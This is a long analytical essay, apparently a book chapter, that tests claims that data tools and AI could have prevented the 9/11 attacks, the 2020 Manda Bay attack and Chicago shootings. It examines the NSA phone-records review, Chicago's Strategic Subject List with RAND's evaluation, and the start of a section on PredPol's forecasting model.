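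A 2026 article in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a version of this argument. The author notes that many of the hijackers used their real names in the United States and that the authorities already knew of them. The author writes that such weak tradecraft "would stand little chance" today because AI can identify threats in real time and modern software can combine different agencies' records. The author also criticizes opponents of such tools, including city councils that restrict gunshot detectors and protesters against the data company Palantir, and warns that this backlash could undo 25 years of progress if left unchecked. The author expects counterterrorism systems to need more data, possibly including school records and children's mental-health notes, and wants officials to be more open about how the systems work.

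The article offers two pieces of evidence. The first is that the United States has prevented another attack on that scale since 2001, which the article credits to intelligence reforms, better sharing and new technology together. This doesn't show how much the technology contributed. The second is the hijackers' carelessness. But if the authorities already knew of these men, finding them was not the main difficulty. The argument also assumes the hijackers would have behaved the same way against better technology. They used their own names because they had no reason not to. Against a system that reliably matched names, al-Qaeda might have sent other people, although it might also have blundered.

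### The caller in San Diego

Officials had used 9/11 in much the same way a decade earlier, to defend a National Security Agency (NSA) programme. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency collected the phone records of most Americans. The records listed which numbers had called each other, but not what anyone said. The programme was called Section 215, after the part of the Patriot Act that the government relied on.

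The phone records program let an analyst with grounds to suspect a phone number enter it into a database and get back the numbers it had been in contact with, then their contacts, then the contacts of those. The program was not AI, but it is relevant because a public body with access to secret files checked, case by case, the benefits that officials claimed for it. The same method would work on an AI tool.

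The officials' best example was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers. In early 2000 the NSA was listening to calls at an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and heard a caller named Khalid. The agency did not have his number, so it did not know that he was in San Diego. Officials argued that if the agency had held everyone's phone records, it could have looked up the safe house, found the San Diego number and alerted the FBI. That might have led to al-Mihdhar's arrest, and through him to other hijackers. The directors of the NSA and the FBI raised the case before Congress in June 2013, and the government also used it in court.

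The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan agency, tested this story in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) and found that the government had not needed the San Diego number to find al-Mihdhar. It called the case "a failure to connect the dots, not a failure to collect enough dots". By early 2000 the CIA knew who he was and that he had a US visa, but it neither told the FBI nor put him on a watchlist. He was living with a long-time FBI informant when he made the calls. He left the country in June 2000 and was able to return the next year because he was still not on a watchlist. In 2001 the CIA and FBI had four more apparent opportunities to look for him.

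The board also found that the government could have got the San Diego number without a database of every American's calls. The NSA already had the safe house's number, so the government could have asked US phone companies for records of calls to and from it. In effect, the board compared the programme with a simple baseline, meaning what a crude rule, chance or existing practice would have achieved on the same case.

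This second finding is strong but not conclusive. The government could have sent that request in 2000, and it did not. Analysts will run a search that takes seconds more often than they will send several companies a request that takes days, and the board accepted that investigators do not pursue some leads because they are short of time. But the database would also have been useless until somebody decided that the Yemen calls were worth a search. Speed would have mattered little, since al-Mihdhar stayed in the country for months.

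### Twelve success stories

After the leaks, the intelligence agencies also listed 54 events in which phone records or a separate programme for intercepting foreigners' messages had "contributed to a success story". Only 12 involved the phone records. The board reviewed all 12, using classified files and briefings, and checked its facts with the agencies before publishing.

The board first described the database's advantages over ordinary requests. The database was faster, it went back five years while phone companies had to keep records for only 18 months, and it showed the contacts of a suspect's contacts. For each case, the board then asked what the phone records had achieved, whether the FBI already had the information, and whether a targeted request would have produced the same information. It sorted the results into seven kinds of success, and some cases fell under more than one.

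| What the phone records did | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped to rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

The fifth row is the al-Mihdhar scenario, in which a known terrorist is in the country unnoticed. Officials had used this case to justify the programme, but the board knew of no instance in seven years in which the programme had detected such a person.

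The most famous item on the list was Najibullah Zazi's plot to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring the emails of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States urgently emailed him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York, where he learned that he was under surveillance and abandoned the plot. The phone records yielded only a previously unknown number for an accomplice, Adis Medunjanin. The FBI already knew about Medunjanin from other sources and did not arrest him until four months later. The phone records therefore contributed to the investigation but had no part in stopping the plot.

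Of the 12 cases, the programme plausibly made a difference only in that of Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a San Diego number had an indirect link to a number in Somalia that it associated with al-Shabaab, a militant group allied to al-Qaeda. The FBI found that the San Diego number was Moalin's, reopened an old investigation of him, and eventually secured the conviction of four men for sending the group money. None of the four was planning an attack. The board thought that the FBI might well have found Moalin anyway, which is also a counterfactual claim, but it conceded that conventional methods might have been slower or less likely to find the link.

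The board concluded that the programme had not made a concrete difference to the outcome of any investigation involving a threat to the United States. This is convincing as a judgment on the past because the agencies picked the cases themselves. If their most favourable examples show little, a fuller list is unlikely to show more.

Three of the five members also concluded that the programme was illegal. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook disagreed, and Brand objected to the way the majority had measured the benefit. She thought it was not enough to ask whether a preventive tool had already stopped an unknown plot, because the phone records might be valuable only when a large plot was under way and analysts had to trace connections very quickly. Some officials told the board that the programme was like fire insurance, which nobody cancels because the house has not burned down.

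The majority answered that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the failed car bomb in Times Square. Three misses are weak evidence, however, because a tool that gave warning of half of all such plots would still miss three in a row one time in eight. Brand was right that the record could not show the programme would be useless in future. But her argument concerns what the database might do, so it does not support officials' claims to Congress about what it had already done. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

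### Three reports and two airfields

Makers of analysis software have a good reply to the board's verdict on 9/11. If the problem was that nobody connected the facts, a tool that connects them sounds like the right remedy, even if a tool that collects more of them was the wrong one. Primer makes this argument about Manda Bay, a US base on the Kenyan coast about 50 miles from Somalia.

At 5.20 a.m. on 5 January 2020, al-Shabaab fired mortars at the part of the base where most of the Americans lived. About a mile away, at the airfield, two soldiers were clearing animals off the runway when one of them saw gunmen in the undergrowth through a thermal scope and mistook them for hyenas. The 30 to 40 attackers killed a soldier and two contract pilots and destroyed six American aircraft.

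Primer's argument comes from General Stephen Townsend, who commanded US forces in Africa at the time of the Manda Bay attack and now advises the company. Before the attack there were three reports, one of a possible attack on an airfield in Kenya, one that mentioned Lamu County, and one about threats to United Nations aircraft. None was remarkable alone, but Lamu County has only two airfields, a commercial airport and the American one. No UN aircraft were based nearby, which suggests that somebody had mistaken American aircraft for the UN's. Primer writes that its software would have grouped the three reports, mapped them and shown them alongside other recent attacks in Kenya, and that the attack "might have been prevented".

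The Pentagon published two inquiries into the Manda Bay attack in March 2022. The first, U.S. Africa Command's *Consolidated Summary of Approved Findings, Recommendations and Action* (2020), identified four broad problems. Leaders had paid too little attention to threats and to guarding the base. They had a poor understanding of the danger. The guard force had inadequate training and plans. Nobody had adjusted the defences after 2016, when an occasional airstrip became a full-time airfield with up to 11 aircraft. Air Force specialists in base protection wrongly believed that guarding the airfield was Kenya's job.

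General Paul Funk then checked that work in the U.S. Army's *Independent Review of the U.S. Africa Command Army Regulation 15-6 Investigation* (2021), and his findings support Primer. He counted eight relevant reports from before the attack and thought they indicated a growing threat. He believed the danger was poorly understood mainly because nobody had analysed the intelligence adequately. One of his colleagues added at the press briefing that no comprehensive analysis of the threat to Manda Bay had existed, according to the transcript in Soldier of Fortune's *Investigation I Complete of Manda Bay al Shabab Terrorist Attack* (2022).

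Townsend had earlier concluded the opposite. As head of Africa Command, he approved the first inquiry's findings with some changes, including a ruling that poor analysis and sharing of intelligence, though real, "did not contribute to the successful attack". He blamed the flawed picture of the threat, but attributed it to years of quiet that had made leaders complacent. His later view is closer to Funk's, and he may have changed his mind. Readers of Primer's page would still want to know about his earlier finding, since he is the page's main witness.

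### What a clearer warning could have changed

Some of the intelligence failures would have been hard for software to fix. The base's own intelligence staff could not get access to some critical reports, and software that handles secret material has to follow the same restrictions. A warning that combined the reports might therefore have appeared at a distant headquarters, where somebody would have had to pass it on. The squadron that guarded the base had lost its intelligence specialist for misconduct about ten days before the attack, and its commander did not ask for a replacement. Other units at the base had received one of the reports but withheld it from him because they did not find it credible. Primer's software would most plausibly have helped with this last failure, since a report that seems incredible alone can seem more credible beside two others.

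The guards also had a general warning. Since 2017 the US military had kept Kenya at its second-highest alert level, which applies when an attack on personnel or facilities is likely. Even so, staff went on visiting the local village and beach, as they had for years without trouble. The squadron had never rehearsed its defence plan. In November 2017 it had asked for a fence around the airfield, but construction was not due to start until mid-2020 and would have taken another 18 months.

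A specific warning in December 2019 would have come too late for the base to build that fence or retrain the guards. But commanders who believed it could presumably have moved the aircraft, or sent earlier for the reaction force that flew in from Djibouti on the evening of the attack. In the weeks afterwards the base cleared the undergrowth and built defences around the whole airfield, so it had the means to act once people were convinced of the danger.

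The inquiries differ on whether any of this would have saved the three men. Africa Command's investigators wrote that several measures could have prevented the attack, but they also thought the attackers would have succeeded even if the base had finished every planned improvement and cleared the undergrowth. U.S. Army reviewers under Funk thought a simple barbed-wire fence might have helped deter the attackers. Funk would not assert that any measure could have prevented the attack, only that several together might have deterred it or reduced the damage. "The enemy has a vote," he wrote. If al-Shabaab chose the airfield because it looked undefended, visible guards might have been enough, but the group might also have attacked a month later or somewhere else.

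### Signals and noise

Even a warning that somebody would have believed has to stand out from all the others. Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian whom Fischhoff quotes on hindsight, made this the theme of *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of the Japanese attack in December 1941. She used "signal" for a clue that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or contradictory clues around it. American code-breakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for months, so they had plenty of signals. She concluded that the Americans failed to foresee the attack because they had too much irrelevant material, not because they had too little that was relevant.

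One of her examples is a message of September 1941 in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. After the attack, it reads like a plan for a bombing raid. At the time, Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, such as Manila, Panama and Seattle, and officers in Washington could see the request as Japanese thoroughness or preparation for sabotage. In late November, Washington warned its commanders in Hawaii that war might be near. The army's commander there thought sabotage was the main danger, so he had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

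Like the signals of 1941, the three reports about Manda Bay stood out only afterwards. Before the attack, an analyst could have connected the report about an airfield with the one about UN aircraft and thought of Nairobi, where the UN has its African headquarters. It is much easier to guess that somebody mistook American aircraft for the UN's after American aircraft have burned. Primer's three reports were also selected from at least eight, and from however many reports concerned other places and came to nothing.

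HSToday's *A 9/11 Retrospective* contains a purer example. Mark Bailey, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, imagines an analyst asking an AI system which people with extremist connections had travelled from Hamburg to Florida flight schools in 2000 and 2001. The system would have found the hijackers, but only somebody who already knew about the plot would have asked about Hamburg and Florida. Bailey is otherwise careful. He thinks AI might have made prevention more likely, but that no technology could have guaranteed it and an over-sensitive system could overwhelm analysts with reports of innocent behaviour.

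The most useful number for judging Primer's claim is how many other clusters, each as suggestive as the one about Lamu County, the same software would have raised from that year's reports. Primer does not give it. As an invented example, suppose that 200 vague reports about the region arrived in 2019. They can be combined into about 1.3 million groups of three. If one group in 10,000 happened to fit together into a place, a target and a threat, there would be about 130 warnings.

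That would not necessarily make the software useless. The attack killed three people and cost about $71.5 million in aircraft and equipment. If reinforcing a base for a while cost $500,000, acting on all 130 warnings would cost $65 million, a little less than the equipment. Acting on every warning would clearly be worthwhile if there were 13 of them, but not if there were 1,300. In practice the limit would be people, because the same reaction force could not be in 130 places. Somebody would have to rank the warnings, and U.S. Africa Command investigators reported a common belief that Manda Bay was the least likely site of its kind in Africa to be attacked. Software that took account of past attacks, as Primer proposes, might well have ranked the base low too, since it had not been attacked in 16 years.

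Still, the software is meant to address a failure that inquiries have found repeatedly, which is that related information was not connected. The CIA did not tell the FBI about al-Mihdhar, the border computer failed to match Tsarnaev's misspelled name, and at Manda Bay one unit kept a report from the officer responsible for defending the site. People are bad at connecting such information, partly because each of them sees only some of it, and it would be silly to reject a tool for doing so merely because its maker chose a flattering example.

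Africa Command now requires any unit that learns of a threat to a base to tell the commander who protects it, even if that commander is in a different chain of command. Primer would have to show how much its software would add to that rule. Anyone with a map can count the airfields in Lamu County in a minute, so the software would have to prompt someone to count them when nobody had thought to.

The military could test whether Primer's software would have warned of the Manda Bay attack. It presumably still holds the reports from 2019, including those that led to nothing. Somebody could load all the reports up to 4 January 2020 into software that has no information about the attack, in the order they arrived, and count the warnings it produces. If Manda Bay were among the first ten, Primer would have a much better argument than the one on its page.

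## Chicago's list of people likely to be shot

Primer has not published how many other warnings its software would have raised in 2019. The Chicago police also kept their figures private until 2017. That year, after a legal dispute with the Chicago Sun-Times, they released the output of a program that scored people by their risk of involvement in a shooting. They removed the names, but anyone can count how many people had a score.

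The police called this output the Strategic Subject List, and journalists called it the "heat list". Miles Wernick's team at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the program, and the police used successive versions from 2012 to 2019. The program drew on work by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who had found that a small number of people account for much of a city's gun violence.

In May 2016, with shootings rising steeply, the new police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, said that about 1,300 people on the list were driving much of the violence. *More on CPD's "strategic subject list"* (Miller, 2016) quotes a news report that he also said about 78% of one weekend's homicide victims, and about 84% of the other people shot, were on the list. After Memorial Day weekend, he told Fox 32 Chicago that 80% of those shot and 100% of the identified offenders were on the list, and concluded that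 "we are looking at the right people" (*Chicago's top cop addresses Memorial Day violence, summer crime*). DNAinfo (2016) reported that he said 70% of murder victims over Labor Day weekend were on the list.

Johnson's remarks made it easy to conclude that the list could have prevented these shootings, though he did not say so outright. The Chicago Tribune's editorial writers thought that "a finite group of known individuals" gave the justice system a manageable place to focus, but that is true only if the group is small.

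### Who had a score

The first version of the program was based on whom the police had arrested together. A person had a first-degree link to someone who later became a homicide victim if the police had arrested the two together, and a second-degree link if the police had arrested each of them with the same third person. The program counted each person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and estimated the person's risk of becoming a homicide victim.

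By August 2016 the police were using version 5, which had dropped these links. It used eight facts about each person: the number of arrests for violence, for drugs and for illegal weapons; age at the latest arrest; the number of times the person had been shot; the number of times the person had been the victim of a serious assault; gang affiliation; and the recent trend in the person's criminal activity. From these it calculated a score of up to 500. It did not use race, sex or neighbourhood. In WTTW News' *Chicago Police Use Algorithm to Predict, Combat Violence*, deputy chief Jonathan Lewin called the inputs "common sense elements" that anybody around a conference table would suggest.

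Age had the largest effect on a person's score. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) estimated that the score fell by about 40 points for each decade of age, and Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, found that age explained about 89% of the variation in scores. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since young people are in much more danger of being shot, but the police could have known that without a program.

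The program scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). It could score a person arrested for speeding but not a gunshot victim with no arrests, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they had arrested. Posadas was puzzled to find about 127,500 people in the released data with no arrests and no gunshot wounds. This is probably because the data counted only arrests for violence, drugs and weapons, so someone arrested for shoplifting would appear to have no arrests.

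The police were meant to use high scores to choose people for a "custom notification", a home visit by an officer, a community member and a social service worker. The visitors would warn the person that he was likely to be shot or to go to prison for shooting someone, and offer help. They would also threaten that prosecutors would seek the highest possible charges if he later committed a crime. A police spokesman said the list was "not used for enforcement", but Chicago magazine found that the department's own press releases about gang raids gave the number of arrested people who had scores.

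### Two sizes of list

The released data cover 398,684 people, about 15% of Chicago's population of 2.7 million. The police said that people came to their attention at a score of 250 or above. Posadas counted 287,404 people above that threshold, about 24 for each of the city's 12,000 officers.

The Tribune had understood Johnson's 1,300 people to be those who scored in the "upper 200s or higher", which cannot be right. A year later, *Police Assign 'Heat Score' To 398,000 People To Track Violence* (Ali, 2017) reported that, according to the police, about 1,400 people scored 480 or more. However, The New York Times found that the lowest score among the top 1,400 people in the released data was 429.

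Johnson's percentages almost certainly referred to everyone with a score, not to the 1,300. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) reports that gunfire kills or injures about 0.1% of Chicago's population each year. That is about 2,700 people, and 2016 was much worse than usual. Eighty percent of 2,700 is 2,160, so a group of 1,300 could not include 80% of a year's victims even if all of them were shot.

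Johnson may have meant that the 1,300 did most of the shooting, which is a separate claim. The New York Times checked a version of it and found that the top 1,400 were involved, as victims or offenders, in less than 20% of the city's gun violence in 2016. This figure may be slightly too high. Being shot raised a person's score by around 20 points, so some people may have reached the top 1,400 only because of a shooting that the analysis then counted. The newspaper thought this leakage had a small effect.

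A share approaching 20% would still be remarkable for 1,400 people, about 0.05% of the population. The program could clearly pick out people in unusual danger, but it could not narrow most of the city's violence down to a group small enough for the police to visit one by one.

The figure of 100% of identified offenders being on the list is weaker evidence than it looks. In the early 2010s the Chicago police made an arrest in under half of homicides and fewer than a tenth of non-fatal shootings, so they identified only a minority of offenders. Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, pointed out that the police may also be more likely to arrest people they are already watching. Being arrested put a person on the list, so if the department recalculated the list daily, as the Tribune reported, and looked up the offenders after arresting them, it would have found all of them there.

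### An arrest record as a simple baseline

Johnson could have got a figure of about 78% without the program, just by checking whether the victims had ever been arrested. In *Gun Violence in Chicago, 2016*, Kapustin, Ludwig and colleagues (2017) found that 79% of the city's homicide victims in 2016 had at least one prior arrest, the same percentage as in 2015.

The percentage for a single weekend is also very imprecise because so few homicides happen in that time. Chicago had 764 homicides in 2016, about 15 a week, and 7 out of 9 is 78%.

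The list apparently reached a similar share of victims to a file of everybody with an arrest history, with fewer than half as many names. The file that researchers used for an earlier year held 873,281 people. But the list was shorter because it went back only four years, and a clerk could apply that rule without any scores. Heller and colleagues provide a good check on this kind of rule. They took everybody with either an arrest or at least two reported victimisations in the previous 50 months, a total of 327,127 people. This group included 67% of the people shot in Chicago over the next 18 months.

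Black men aged 15 to 34 were 4% of the population and more than half of the homicide victims, so their share of the deaths was at least 12 times their share of the population. People on the list were 15% of the population and, by Johnson's figure, 78% of the victims, so their share of the deaths was only about five times their share of the population. No police force could lawfully use race and age in this way, but the comparison shows how little it meant to be on the list. Chicago magazine calculated that 56% of the city's Black men in their twenties had a score.

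### Longer lists catch more victims

Flagging more people never lowers a tool's capture rate. Much of the Strategic Subject List's large apparent improvement between 2013 and 2016 came from counting more people as being on it.

| People counted as on the list | Number | Violence that involved them |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot list, 2013 | 426 | 0.7% of homicide victims over a year |
| Top scorers, 2016 | 1,400 | Under 20% of gun violence |
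| Everybody with a score, 2016 | 398,684 | About 78% of one weekend's homicide victims |

The rows measure slightly different things, and the program changed between 2013 and 2016. Heller and colleagues show the effect of length more cleanly because they used one model and one outcome. They trained their own model on Chicago police records, used it to rank people by their risk of being shot, and then checked who was shot in the 18 months from April 2018. To avoid leakage, they trained it only on data from earlier periods.

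| People flagged, from the highest risk down | Share of them shot (precision) | Share of all victims (capture rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13% | Just under 2% |
| 3,381 | Almost 9% | Almost 9% |
| 327,127 | 0.7% | 67% |
| Whole city, 2.7 million | 0.1% | 100% |

The two percentages in the row for 3,381 people are equal because that was also the number of people shot. No row has both high precision and a high capture rate. An official who quotes the 13% and the 67% together, without saying that they belong to lists of very different lengths, would wrongly imply that one list achieved both. Johnson made the same mistake in May 2016 when he combined the size of a short list with the capture rate of a long one.

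### The pilot of 2013

These figures describe who was on the list, but they do not show whether it reduced shootings. That would require comparing what happened with what would have happened without the list. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, attempted this comparison for the pilot. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) followed for a year the 426 people whom the police had put on the list on 26 March 2013.

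A randomised trial would have been best, but the police would not choose people for the list at random. They had planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each district and everybody with the maximum score. But some districts had few high scorers, and staff at headquarters changed some of the names based on their own intelligence. As a result, many high scorers stayed off the list, and the researchers could use them for comparison.

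Saunders and colleagues began with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. For each one, they estimated the probability p that a person with the same age, arrest history, links and other characteristics would have been on the list, and assigned a weight of p/(1 − p). Somebody with an even chance of being on the list therefore counted as one person, and somebody with a 5% chance counted as about a twentieth of one. The weighted group closely resembled the 426 people on the list in most respects and carried about as much information as 273 people. Its average risk score was still lower, at 209 against 269, so the researchers adjusted for that too.

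| Outcome within a year | Likelihood for people on the list, relative to similar people not on it | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Shot | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Killed | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the list had no effect. The researchers found no sign that being on the list changed a person's risk of being shot. But the study was small, and its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.37 to 1.75, so the list could have cut the risk by more than half or raised it by three-quarters without the study detecting it.

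Only three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list, a capture rate of less than 1%. By contrast, 79% of the 405 had a criminal history, the same share that Kapustin's team later found. If the police had protected all three victims on the list, 402 people would still have died, unless the police had also stopped people on the list from killing others.

The three deaths also show that the early program had some predictive power. They made up 0.7% of the list, about 47 times the citywide rate. Saunders and colleagues' figure of 233 times the rate of an average resident is actually the ratio to residents without a criminal record. Even so, 423 of the 426 people on the list survived the year.

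The one clear difference was that nine people on the list were arrested for shootings, against five in the matched group. These are small numbers, and the researchers tested several outcomes, so the true ratio could easily be far from 2.88. If the difference is real, the list may have made people more violent, perhaps by provoking them, or made the police more likely to arrest them. The police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked for suspects among the people on the list, which favours the second explanation. Dates could have helped to settle the question, because the list cannot have provoked a shooting that happened before it existed. But the records gave the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests, and four of those five shootings came after the list began.

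Saunders and colleagues say that the pilot may have improved justice by helping to solve more shootings. That would be a real benefit, but a different one from preventing shootings. Arresting more gunmen should eventually prevent some shootings too, but the researchers saw no sign of this within the year.

### A fall that began too early

The researchers also looked for a citywide effect, using monthly homicide counts going back to 2004. They fitted a statistical model that allowed for the usual rise in summer and fall in winter, then tested whether homicides had dropped to a lower level when the list began. They estimated a drop of 3.9 homicides a month. The 95% interval ran from 0.22 to 7.58, so the result was statistically significant.

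A drop of 3.9 a month is about 47 a year. A police department could have cited a proper statistical test to claim that the list was saving 47 lives a year, and the claim would have been wrong. Saunders and colleagues repeated the test with false start dates, on which nothing had happened.

| Start date given to the model | Estimated fall in homicides per month |
|---|---|
| October 2012 (false) | 4.2 |
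| November 2012 (false) | 4.1 |
| December 2012 (false) | 4.5 |
| January 2013 (false) | 4.5 |
| February 2013 (false) | 6.3 |
| March 2013 (false) | 5.5 |
| April 2013 (true) | 3.9 |
| May 2013 (false) | 3.0, not significant |

Every false start date before the list began gives a larger fall in homicides than the true date does. The test splits the months into two groups at the chosen date and compares their homicide levels. Homicides were already dropping before the list existed, so wherever the researchers put the dividing line in those months, the later group was lower. If the list had caused the drop, the largest fall should have appeared at or near the true date.

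The annual totals in Kapustin and colleagues help explain the pattern. Chicago had 437 homicides in 2011, 506 in 2012 and 421 in 2013. Experts thought a mild winter was partly responsible for the unusually high total in 2012. More ordinary years tend to follow unusually bad ones whatever anybody does, and officials tend to start new programmes after bad years. Almost any programme Chicago introduced in early 2013 would therefore have seemed to work.

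A rough calculation would also have raised doubts. Police could have averted 47 homicides a year by intervening with the 426 people on the list only if about one in nine of them had been on course to kill or be killed that year. Nothing in the study suggests a rate close to that, though the list could in theory have reduced violence among people who were not on it.

The test with false dates shows that the fall in 2013 is not evidence that the list worked, but it does not rule out an effect. Monthly homicides typically varied by about ten either side of their average, so nobody could have seen an effect of two or three lives a year in the city's totals.

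Critics can make the same mistake. Homicides rose from 485 in 2015 to 764 in 2016, just as the police were relying more on the list, and ABC7 Chicago reported that the renewed emphasis on it "hasn't curbed crime". But Kapustin and colleagues could not find a cause for the surge, which might have been slightly smaller or slightly larger without the list. If the police had introduced the list in January 2016 instead of March 2013, a before-and-after comparison would have made it look very harmful.

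### What commanders did with the names

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot* describes Shaquon Thomas, a 19-year-old rapper whose score of more than 500 put him near the top of the list. He had already survived one shooting before he died in another in May 2015, in what the police called a gang feud. The program had the right data and flagged him, so in his case the failure to prevent the harm came at a later step.

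The pilot also usually failed at this step, because nobody had decided what should follow a flag. Headquarters sent each of the 22 district commanders a list of names and let them decide how to use it. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district. In seven districts, officers went to find the people on the list, usually at home. In ten, officers were to make contact if they happened to notice someone on the list, especially if the person was acting suspiciously. The other five did some of both.

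The researchers also watched 48 presentations at the meetings where senior officers questioned commanders about crime in their areas. In more than two-thirds, nobody mentioned the list. Senior officers gave advice on it in fewer than one in five, and the researchers saw no sign that anybody followed up on the advice. Only one district ran a formal programme of visits with a non-profit organisation, and the visits covered less than 5% of the people on the list.

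So for most people, being on the list meant more encounters with the police. People on the list were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded contact with an officer. Many already met the police often, and it is hard to see how one more conversation with a patrol officer would stop someone from shooting them.

The score combined the risk of shooting somebody with the risk of being shot, which made it difficult to choose a better action. A likely victim may need help to move away, while a likely gunman may need a warning or an investigation. Upturn quotes Papachristos as saying that police know what to do with a dangerous street corner but not with a list of people in a high-risk network.

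Jessica Saunders, the evaluation's lead author, told Chicago magazine that a more accurate list would probably not have changed the findings. Without an intervention, she said, "it almost doesn't matter how good the list is". The study could not show whether this kind of programme would work if the police carried it out properly, since they had not done so.

### Better versions and the end of the programme

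The Chicago Police Department replied within days of the evaluation's publication with *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). It accepted that the home visits had shown no benefit in their first months, but argued that the findings were out of date because RAND had studied version 1 of the program and the police were now using version 5, which it described as "more than 3 times as accurate". It added that every district now made home visits and that the regular review meetings covered them. It also pointed out, correctly, that RAND had not tested how well the program predicted violence.

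The claim of better accuracy is plausible. The developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. In the pilot, 6.8% of the people on the list were involved in a shooting within 12 months, as victims or as people arrested for one. At that rate, about 10% would have been involved within 18 months, so 29% is almost three times as high. The comparison is imperfect because an arrest for a shooting depends partly on whom the police suspect, and the police were using the list to find suspects.

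But 29% of 400 people is 116. Even if all of them were victims, they would have been only about 3% of the roughly 4,000 people shot in Chicago over a typical 18 months. Greater accuracy improved prediction, which was already the step working best, but the steps after it were weak. According to figures that Freddy Martinez, a data activist, obtained through a freedom of information request and Chicago magazine reported, the police attempted 1,024 home visits in 2016 and completed 558. Only 26 people went on to attend a meeting where social workers and others offered support. During six months of the same year, the police arrested 280 people who had scores, in four gang raids.

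Such predictions may be better used to offer people help. Heller and colleagues calculated that if a programme could halve the risk for their top 500 people, it would be worth spending up to $123,500 on each of them, because shootings are so costly to society. The programme would avert about 32 shootings in 18 months, roughly 1% of the city's total. Heller's team warned against using the predictions to direct policing, partly because most of the people flagged would not be shot, and wrongly offering someone a place on a social programme does far less harm than unjustified police attention. A related model was already helping to choose men for a voluntary programme in Chicago, and no information went to the police. Heller's team describes the evidence on whether any such programme can halve the risk as limited.

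RAND's figure of 2.88 compares people on the list with similar people who were not on it, so it estimates what being on the list did to them. It does not measure how well the scores predicted shootings, so RAND did not show that they failed to predict them. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) therefore goes too far when it states that the list "was shown to be predictive not of involvement in future gun violence" but of future arrest. Heller's team built a program that predicted well who would be shot, an outcome that does not depend on whom the police choose to arrest.

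The Chicago Office of Inspector General reviewed the programme as it was ending and found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. The police department had told the public in 2016 that "repeated quantitative evaluations" showed its model to be very accurate, so either those evaluations did not meet the inspectors' standard or they did not exist. A federal grant was meant to pay for testing version 5.

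The inspectors also found that nobody had updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. People first arrested during those two and a half years had no score, and those who stayed out of trouble kept their old ones. The only training material for commanders described version 3. One commander estimated that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police's own data listed only 16.3% as confirmed gang members. Every officer could look up anybody's score. As late as 2019, emails to the mayor's office about the previous day's shootings sometimes noted whether a victim or offender had a score.

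The police had received $3.8 million in federal grants for the programme and had no plan for when the money ran out. In August 2019 they still did not have a copy of the software from the Illinois Institute of Technology. They stopped using the scores on 1 November 2019, but officers continued the home visits, choosing whom to visit by other means.

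## Software that predicts where crime will happen

Unlike Chicago's program, which scored people, the PredPol software used by police in dozens of American cities scored places. For each police shift, it analyzed reports of past crimes and marked small boxes on a map where crimes such as burglary and robbery were most likely. Officers could spend time in the boxes between calls. The company, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, claimed that the officers' presence would deter crime.

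### From earthquakes to burglaries

A large earthquake usually sets off smaller ones nearby, and seismologists describe the pattern with a model called an epidemic-type aftershock sequence. Burglary follows a similar pattern. After one break-in, the same house and its neighbours are at higher risk for a while, perhaps because the burglar comes back. PredPol's founders borrowed the model, and Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, set it out. The expected rate of crime in box n at time t is

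λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μₙ depends on how much crime the box has had over the past year. The sum includes earlier crimes in the same box, at times tᵢ. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω controls how fast that extra risk fades.

As an invented example, suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary yesterday adds about 0.018 to today's rate, nearly doubling it. A month after the burglary, it adds only 0.001.

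The records do not show which crimes were aftershocks, so the program estimates the probability that an earlier crime set off each one. It starts with a guess at the three parameters, calculates the probabilities from it, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. In the trials it did this every day at 4 a.m. and put the 20 highest-scoring boxes, each 150 metres square, on a map for each shift.

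Most of the forecast came from the background rate, so the map largely showed blocks where crime had been high for a year, with some adjustment for recent events. In one Los Angeles police division, 97% of the boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there after 30 days.

### The developers' trials in Los Angeles and Kent

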